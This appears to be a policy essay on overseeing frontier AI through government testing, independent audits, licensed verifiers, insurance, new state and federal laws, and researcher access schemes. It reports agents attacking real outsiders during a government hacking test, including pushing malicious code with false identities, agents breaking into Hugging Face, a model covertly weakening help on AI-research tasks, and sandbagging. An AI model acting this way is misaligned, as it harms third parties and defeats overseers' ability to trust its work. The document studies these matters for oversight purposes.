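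AISI's hardest network so far, "Zero Energy", shows what an adviser can do with a result. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped to review its defences. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no planted weakness. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

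Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The typical successful run cost $168 with the newer Astra model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had automatic protection but no security team, and a badly configured router let the models reach internal systems from the start. Because the models began with that access, the test provides little evidence about whether they could break in from outside.

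The NCSC responded by telling British organisations to reassess their defences and to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, NCSC deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports that the prime minister saw the findings before publication. A developer could have run the same experiment, but it would have found it harder to get a national security agency to act on the results within a day.

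The model had been on general sale for two weeks by then. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. AISI's work helped network defenders, but there is no sign that it affected OpenAI's decision to sell the model.

### Goodwill, scope, politics and staff

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. A company that resents a harsh report could refuse to provide its next model. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) doubts that CAISI is independent of industry at all, because the center describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

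Legislation could remove much of this dependence, as the Hawley and Blumenthal bill tries to do. AISI's report on Astra is also some evidence that a body without legal power can publish bad news about a company whose cooperation it needs. But it is only one case, and outsiders cannot tell which tests AISI chose not to request. A government needs no permission to test models whose weights are public. AISI has tested several of these, and found two recent ones about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

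Hatheway also objects that CAISI concentrates on national security and neglects concerns such as privacy and the reliability of information. This is less true of AISI, which has studied persuasion, fraud and how voters use chatbots. But the objection still has some force, because governments' clearest advantage over other testers is their secret knowledge of weapons and attackers, so the strongest argument for government testing favours testing focused on national security.

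Government testers answer to voters through politicians, who may favour some companies over others. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), citing Axios, reports that in September 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, said "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked". Two days later the Pentagon still called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had applied after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Neither statement shows that anyone interfered with a test, but a developer could reasonably wonder whether its results would depend on its relations with the government.

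Blind assessments, which the Senate bill encourages, would make favouritism harder. Publishing the methods and results would also help, because voters could check them, but the government couldn't do this for classified tests.

Governments also struggle to match industry pay. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. But AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, about six months after it began, which suggests that the problem is manageable.

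### When the tester's agents attack outsiders

Government testing can cause harm. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

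In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI bears much of the responsibility. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to infer that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough. Nobody was watching the runs live. General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

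Defenders of public testing can reply that developers have done the same or worse. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations during the company's own tests. The danger comes from running capable agents with weak containment, whoever runs them. This is a fair defence of AISI when it is compared with developers, but each additional tester still adds another place where someone runs a dangerous model with its safeguards off.

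AISI's conduct afterwards is a better reply. It published its account within about a week, warned the people affected, and said it would ask METR for an independent review. It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and it ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. The incident also helped inspire the Astra test, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios that AISI built to study how often models behave this way. AISI still makes mistakes in setting up its tests, such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, but that mistake could not affect anyone outside because the internet was off.

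The incident also suggests a reason for an advisory institute, rather than a regulator, to run the experiments. If a model attacked the public during a regulator's own experiment, the regulator would have to investigate itself or leave unpunished a violation for which it would have fined a company. A separate institute could answer to the regulator like any other tester.

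## The case for independent auditors

A government institute can test a model thoroughly and still not know whether the company that built it kept its promises. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outsiders during hacking challenges, but it could not learn from its tests which of OpenAI's internal rules applied to such behaviour or who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. An auditor can find this out by examining the company's records and interviewing its staff.

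Brundage and colleagues describe in detail how auditors would use non-public information to check a developer's claims and measure its practices against a standard. An auditor might check, for example, a company's claim that it ran a particular test before release. The standard might come from the law, good industry practice or the company's own published policy.

The paper argues that it would not be enough for developers to publish more, because some safety details have to stay secret and most readers could not interpret them anyway. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by reading a company's private accounts and publishing an opinion that investors can use.

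The paper proposes that private organisations, both companies and nonprofits, do most of this work. It argues that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that dividing up oversight prevents any one institution from having too much power. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit them and punish negligent ones. The argument about expertise is weaker in Britain, where AISI has built a capable technical staff. The US commerce secretary's remarks about trusting Anthropic seem to strengthen the case for dividing power.

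Contributors to the paper include staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions. These organisations could all gain from more demand for outside assessment, so they have an interest in the conclusion too.

### Auditing the whole company

Outside assessors currently focus mostly on models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of everything else the company does. They call this mistake an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

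- A developer has many models at once, including unfinished versions, custom versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the best-known model may miss a more dangerous one.
- The software around a model changes. A developer can connect a new tool or relax a filter, and an audit of the old arrangement no longer describes the product.
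- Safe parts can make an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software has it work through a long series of smaller steps.
- A company may protect its public product well and its model weights badly. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards. According to the paper, at least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

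Two incidents in 2026 support this view. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a testing environment, and the agent that reached a public chatbot in September was still in training, so an audit of OpenAI's released products would not have covered them.

Auditors would therefore examine models, computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. Records of computing power can reveal a large training run that the company did not mention, and interviews can reveal that staff routinely skip parts of a policy that seems sound as written. The paper also recommends that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft or sabotage, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. According to the paper, the frontier AI laws of California and New York omit the last of these entirely.

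Auditing a whole company is much harder than testing a model. Nobody has a standard method for combining interviews, computer logs and test results into a single judgement about a company, and the paper calls for research to develop one. Until one exists, two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about the same evidence.

### The four assurance levels

Readers need to know how thorough an audit was before they can decide how much to rely on its findings. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Each level includes all the access given at the level below.

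| Level | What the auditor sees | What a reader may conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a black-box interface, including its chain of thought; some documents about that system; a few key staff | Standard tests and a check of the documents found no glaring problem with this system | The auditor mostly trusts the company's statements and could miss abilities that take great skill to draw out |
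| AAL-2, moderate: several months or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; computing records; full safety cases; records of decisions; staff from several departments | In the areas the auditor sampled, the company did what it claimed | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs or sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high: several years | All models, including their weights; training data; internal messages about safety; any system or decision the auditor asks about | The findings are very likely true, and the company has no large secret training run | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
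| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; hardware; facilities at short notice, with several independent teams inspecting | The findings hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that even well-resourced experts have not thought of |

A high level means the auditor is confident in its findings, even if it found that the company's safeguards are terrible.

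In the paper's example of an AAL-1 finding, a three-week evaluation found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This would show only that one system did not display this ability in one set of tests. It would be weak evidence about the company's other models, or about what a more skilled tester might have got the same model to do. According to the paper, one of the first audits at this level was METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, which came before the review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report.

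At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. They might then report that the company followed its own release procedure. Such an audit could explain why OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol but shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

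Under AAL-3, auditors have the authority to look anywhere, and their funding must come from someone other than the company. AAL-4 borrows from arms control. It is meant for uses such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. Its guess was that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, again with heavy investment. Its cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top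 two levels.

The most important dividing line is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and negligence but will probably miss deliberate fraud. Financial auditors have long struggled with this distinction, since the public tends to think an audit guarantees that there is no fraud. Someone who believes that AI companies would lie about a dangerous model should not find AAL-2 very reassuring. But most of the failures outsiders have documented so far are less sinister. METR found misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and Google published a safety report weeks late. An AAL-2 audit would have a good chance of catching problems like these.

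Under the proposal, audit findings would also come with conditions and would lapse when those conditions no longer held. This is sensible given how quickly AISI's first results for Claude Mythos Preview went out of date. Companies could fix problems before the auditor published. Fixing problems is the main purpose of an audit, but published reports will then tend to look good, so readers will need to know what the auditor first found as well as the final result.

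### Regulatory markets

Some proposals go further and have private organisations take over part of the regulator's job. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, calls her version "regulatory markets". As the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains, the government sets the safety outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must pay one of these regulators to oversee it. The private regulators work out the technical standards and compete for customers, while the government holds them accountable for the results.

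Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has proposed a similar system called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Most current bills call the licensed bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

The argument for this arrangement is that legislators and officials understand frontier models less well than developers do, and any detailed test they write into law may be obsolete within a year. A private verifier works more closely with the technology and can change its methods without waiting for a new law. Competition also gives it a reason to find better and cheaper ways of checking the same outcome. Fathom stresses that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable in practice.

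The difficulty is that someone has to specify the outcome. The standard in the main federal bill is "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", which leaves verifiers to decide what counts as adequate. This is one of the most consequential decisions in the process, and a government that leaves it to verifiers delegates much more than technical detail.

### The problem of developers hiring their own referees

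The Institute for Law and AI objects that, under most of these proposals, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Suppose one licensed verifier insists on three months of difficult tests and another offers a certificate after three weeks. A developer in a hurry will prefer the second, and the strict verifier will lose business, so competition could reward leniency as easily as good testing.

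Supporters can answer that the threat of losing its licence will keep a verifier careful. That threat works well when bad inspections soon lead to visible failures, but the disasters that frontier AI laws aim to prevent are rare and may never have happened before. A careless verifier could go years without a disaster and look as good as a careful one. To tell the two apart, the government would have to inspect their work directly, which requires some of the expertise that the system was supposed to let it do without.

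Brundage and colleagues accept that auditor bias is a serious danger. They propose that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder to seek out a lenient auditor, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US public companies. A later section weighs the evidence on auditor bias from other industries.

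A more direct solution is to stop companies from choosing their own assessors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate that each large company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million if it contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That amount would easily cover an audit at any of the four levels. The fund would also rotate assessors so that none became too attached to one company. However, unless a law required contributions, a company that disliked the fund's assessors could stop paying.

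### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI prefers to make developers buy liability insurance. The insurer would assess a developer's risks before deciding whether to cover it and how much to charge, and would have to pay if the developer were liable for harm its model caused. An insurer that did a lax inspection to please a customer would therefore risk its own money, whereas a verifier that did the same would already have collected its fee.

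Combining inspection with insurance has an old precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection organisations, which now check cars and medical devices, to that association.

Boilers are much easier to insure than frontier AI. A boiler explosion does limited damage in one place, and insurers can learn from past explosions. Frontier AI could cause losses in many countries at once, and insurers have little past experience to use in calculating a premium. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers already exclude harm from AI altogether. If the law made insurance compulsory and nobody would sell it, the government would have to ban frontier development, insure it with public money or drop the requirement.

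Insurance is also least effective against the worst disasters. An insurer can lose no more than the policy covers or its own assets can pay, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse. Compulsory cover could therefore improve precautions against expensive but ordinary harms, such as an AI agent damaging a customer's systems, while leaving the incentive to prevent an engineered pandemic much too weak.

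The proposal also depends on liability law. If victims can't prove that a model caused their losses, the insurer won't have to pay and has less reason to inspect carefully. And an insurer without its own AI experts would still have to hire someone to examine the models. Having that person work for the insurer would be an improvement, but it would not remove the need for access to the models, standards and skilled auditors.

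### What Illinois requires

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to have independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits from 2028 for developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year.

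The developer picks the auditor and can pay it, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. These rules prevent the crudest forms of bribery, but an auditor that wants the job again next year still has a reason to keep the developer happy.

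The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention testing a model or getting a version without safeguards. An auditor could argue that its work requires both, but a developer could reply that "materials" means documents.

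The audit's main limitation is the standard it applies. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, the most important of which is that the developer must follow its own framework. The Act lists topics the framework has to cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights and risks from internal use, but the developer decides where to set the thresholds. A developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that had made precise and demanding promises.

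The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could harm security, but must describe and justify what it removed. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it on the same grounds.

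A bad audit report does not stop a release. If it shows that a developer broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a developer that has no audit, so the maximum penalty for a first missed audit is about the same as Brundage and colleagues' starting price for an AAL-2 audit. The threat of bad publicity is likely to matter more than the fine to a company with billions in revenue.

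### What California requires

California's governor signed two laws on auditors, SB 813 and its companion AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither is much like the Illinois law. SB 813 doesn't require any developer to have an audit. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation and how it can lose that status.

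Under SB 813, a developer that wants an audit chooses the auditor and may pay it market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The bill gives the auditor no legal right of access, so what it can see would depend on the contract. Nobody has to publish the audit or send it to the state. A verification organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company.

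An audit under SB 813 has consequences only in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that, under an early draft, a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated private body had certified its model, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators passed a version without this shield against lawsuits, although the Institute for Law and AI described the bill with the shield as having failed.

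Without the shield, SB 813 no longer lets a developer gain strong legal protection by hiring a verifier it chose, but it also gives developers less reason to hire one. Connecticut compromised with a pilot scheme under which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely.

According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A registry makes it easier for developers to find a qualified auditor and for the public to see who audits AI. Neither of the two laws requires audits now, but together they prepare California to require them later.

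### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is closer to Hadfield's model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four other members of the House. It was referred to committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of early September.

A federal under secretary would license and oversee verification organisations, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). "Very large" developers, described by PolicyRisk as those with over $5 billion in revenue, would have to hire one. The verifier would assess whether the company's safety framework adequately reduced catastrophic risk. This test is more demanding than the one in Illinois, because a company could follow its framework and still fail if the framework was too weak.

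The developer would probably choose and pay its verifier, as the Institute for Law and AI complains, but it would have to choose a licensed one. The verifier would report to federal overseers, so the developer would have less control over what the government learned than it has under the Illinois law.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend or restrict the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. PolicyRisk lists penalties of up to $10 million and ten years in prison for disobeying such an order. A verifier's report could supply the evidence for an order. But many unfavorable reports would describe weak safeguards or a poorly run company, and it would be hard to show that these posed an imminent danger.

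The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers for audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. If Congress passed it before 2028, it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place. The largest developers would instead be subject to a better-designed requirement, but a developer with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion might face no compulsory audits.

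### Whether there are enough auditors

These laws require few audits. Annual AAL-2 audits of the six companies whose executives signed the White House document would cost about $6 million a year in total at Brundage and colleagues' starting price. METR's reported funding commitments of about $71 million could pay for more than a decade of these audits if METR spent them on nothing else. Company-wide audits at AAL-3 would cost several times as much but would still be cheap for the companies.

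Skilled and independent people are harder to find than money. Developers and governments keep using the same few organisations. METR has evaluated OpenAI's models, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and signed up to assess OpenAI's training, and AISI said it would ask METR to review its own accident. A systematic mistake by METR could affect the assessment of several leading developers at once. The shortage also undermines the remedies for bias, because nobody can rotate auditors every few years, or make them wait before taking a job in the industry, with only a handful of qualified teams.

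Accounting and consulting firms could supply more staff. They know how to review internal controls and handle confidential documents but have less experience drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors, so that one team could check a company's decisions while others tested its security or its models' knowledge of biology. Illinois's rule on technical experience seems to allow this. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to prepare after the law's passage.

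Frontier AI also lacks generally accepted auditing standards comparable to those in accounting, although Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts with terms specific to each job. California's criteria for recognising auditors are due by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois requirement begins, so the first Illinois audits may have to start without them.

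The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has tried to fill part of the gap with AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Common conditions would help a small evaluator refuse a bad contract, since it could point out that its competitors would refuse too. Readers could also compare these conditions with the agreements that METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have signed. But conditions for doing an evaluation can't settle how much risk is acceptable or what evidence is enough to show that a model is below that level, so two auditors could both meet AEF-1 and reach opposite verdicts on the same company.

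## The case for opening models to outside researchers

Auditors work through questions that a law, standard or contract has set in advance. Supporters of wider access argue that some serious failures would not occur to anyone writing those questions. A few evaluators with similar training and tests will tend to overlook the same things. Hundreds of researchers with their own questions, languages and specialities are more likely to find an unexpected failure.

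*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists problems that outsiders found in released models. Some found weaknesses in how models handled languages with little training data. Others found that customers could remove a model's safeguards by retraining it through the developer's own service. An artist who tested the image generator Midjourney reported a "visual plagiarism problem".

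These cases show that outsiders find real flaws, but they don't show that a good team of hired evaluators would have missed them. More researchers also don't guarantee more varied testing. According to the same paper, most of this work concentrated on Meta's and OpenAI's models, and many researchers waited to see what others could do without being penalized before designing their own tests.

Replication is a stronger reason to open models to outside researchers. When several teams can run the same experiment, one team's mistake is unlikely to last long. The Federation of American Scientists complained in 2024 that companies did not release evaluations that others could reproduce. Outsiders still cannot reproduce some important results. For example, they could not repeat OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding tasks without the data.

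### What gets in the way

To find out whether a safeguard works, a researcher has to try to break it, and developers' terms of service often forbid that. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five had rules against abusing the platform, which often covered getting around safeguards, and the paper concludes that such rules prohibit even valuable research. OpenAI also barred national security work without its approval, but the paper found no obvious way to apply for that approval. The study examined the terms and did not include interviews with researchers, so it shows what companies could punish but not how often they do so.

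Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account without explanation. A ban can also stop researchers' other work, because they use the same accounts for it. The paper suggests that some researchers choose milder tests to avoid this risk.

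A company could also sue researchers, because US law allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorisation or get around technical protections on copyrighted work. Longpre and colleagues cite a copyright case in which OpenAI argued that the New York Times had hacked its model by testing it. The newspaper was suing OpenAI at the time, so the case is weak evidence that a developer would take an academic to court, but a university's lawyers might still advise against taking the risk.

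Researchers with permission to test a model may not see enough to interpret their results. Developers often hide the chain of thought, and OpenAI (2026) asks people to report it as a flaw when a model's output reveals proprietary information about its reasoning.

Researchers also need the model to stay the same while they study it. Once a developer updates or retires a model, nobody can repeat the original experiment. Researchers raised a more serious objection in June 2026, when Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that the model would detect "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user (Willison, 2026). The affected tasks included debugging AI code and improving neural network designs, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

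Anthropic apologised and made the restrictions visible, but kept them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics had called the policy "secret sabotage". While the limits were hidden, anyone using the public model to measure Claude's ability to do AI research might have got a result that was much too low without knowing why.

Other tests are too expensive for outside researchers to run. A hundred successful runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's on AISI's hardest network would cost about $17,000. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Academics therefore depend on corporate partnerships to get it, and she says this influences the questions they ask.

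### Ways to widen access

Proposals for removing these obstacles differ most in who chooses the researchers and who controls what they publish.

| Proposal | Who selects the researchers | What they can see | Do they need permission to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Nobody; anyone who follows the rules qualifies | The public product | No, but they must report serious flaws first and wait |
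| Coordinated flaw disclosure | Nobody | The public product | Depends on the recipient's rules |
| Researcher access programme | The developer, or a university it trusts | The public product, sometimes with free credits or deeper access | Depends on the contract; some demand secrecy |
| Public computing power | A public body or university | Everything inside a downloadable model, but only the interface of a closed one | Not from the body that supplies the computers |
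| Legal right of access | A regulator | Whatever the law specifies | No; the law can require publication |

### Safe harbour

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour, and an open letter supported the request. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would try not to ban their accounts and would let anyone it banned appeal through a transparent process. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

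Researchers would not need approval to start work, but they would have to be able to justify their conduct afterwards. The paper's most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Otherwise, a company embarrassed by a finding could decide that the researcher had broken the rules.

Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues" in 2024, although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. They also found that Cohere, a smaller developer, offered some protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

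Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises not to sue people who look for ordinary security flaws in its websites and software. But it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", the work safety researchers most need to do. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) by email, so it seems to want the findings without promising to protect the people who produce them. It also reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide who has acted in good faith, an arrangement the 2024 paper had criticised.

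In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, published a safe harbour that any of them can adopt. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026) commits a company that adopts it to waive conflicting terms of service for good-faith research and not to take legal action over it, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections. It applies to research that people report to the company while its programme is active. The statement does not mention account bans, so it supplies the legal half of the 2024 proposal but leaves out most of the technical half.

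The framework is voluntary, as CyberScoop notes, and it is unclear which leading developers have adopted it. In May 2026, HackerOne's record for a closed Anthropic programme listed protection for security research, but the field for AI research was blank. Anthropic had already moved its reports to a newer programme, so the blank field doesn't show whether it has adopted the framework.

A company also can't protect researchers from criminal law. Testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children could be a crime. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidelines for such cases and, where appropriate, provide legal protection.

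### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes the same procedure for AI. It defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and scope, so the procedure would cover much more than security.

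The same trick can work on many companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors. A researcher who wants everyone to fix a shared flaw has to report it to each company separately, using forms that range from 7 fields to 53. Many of the researchers the team spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting systems. Nine systems allowed public disclosure, but only three accepted anonymous reports, which matters to researchers who fear a ban.

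The paper introduces FLARE-AI, a single form with six required fields that lets a researcher send the same report to several developers, security agencies and public databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a similar clearing house, where Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about its Llama models. Researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form on flaws they had already found, but nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

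Even a report that reaches the right people may not become public. OpenAI (2025) publishes outsiders' technical security findings in a standard public list, but its policy does not extend this to model safety flaws. In its policy on security flaws, Anthropic tells researchers to wait for written notice before they publish. The company says it only wants to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline, and without one a company can delay publication indefinitely.

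### Access programmes and bounties

A developer can instead choose researchers and give them credits, special permissions or prizes. OpenAI's biology bounty rewards a "universal" jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five dangerous biology questions in a set. The prize was $25,000 when OpenAI launched the programme for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), the company later raised it to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

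OpenAI vets participants in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and puts "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a confidentiality agreement. There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but the agreement also covers findings, so participants could not tell the public how easily the safeguards failed, even if they left out the method. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* likewise keeps its test questions, the details of its safeguards and the names of other participants confidential. These programmes can help a developer fix a model but do little to help outsiders check the developer's claims.

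OpenAI's broader safety bounty, launched in March 2026, is open to public applications. It covers attacks in which hidden text takes control of a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private campaigns.

Letting developers choose which researchers get access also invites favouritism. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get access, and that many programmes did not tell applicants they had been rejected. They suggest that universities or nonprofits choose the researchers instead. Each institution would get its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. Meta has already let the University of Michigan act as an intermediary for research on its social media data. A developer could still refuse to work with institutions that employ its critics.

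### Public computing power

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and other resources with researchers, could pay for experiments and help choose who gets access. Hatheway wants to go further and fund a network of independent institutes, with their own computers, that would test models before and after release and publish the results.

Publicly funded computing is most useful for models that anyone can download. Researchers can inspect such a model's internals, keep an unchanged copy so that others can repeat the work, and continue without an account that a company could ban. For closed models, public money can help pay for access, but researchers must still use the developer's service and obey its terms. The credits available through the US programme also come partly from developers.

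### A legal right of access

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act shows how a government could stop companies from choosing which researchers get access. A national regulator vets researchers who want to study the risks of the largest online platforms and search engines, and can then require a company to give them data. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and make their results freely available. If a company objects that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, the regulator decides whether to change the request.

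Davidson and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the EU's Digital Services Act covers language models. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act requires developers to test their models but sets no minimum conditions for outside access. Copying Article 40 of the Digital Services Act into AI law would not be enough. Platform researchers mostly want records of what users saw and did, but AI researchers also want to run new experiments, sometimes on a version without safeguards. The law would therefore have to give them a right to use the model as well as a right to data.

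### Misuse, copying and privacy

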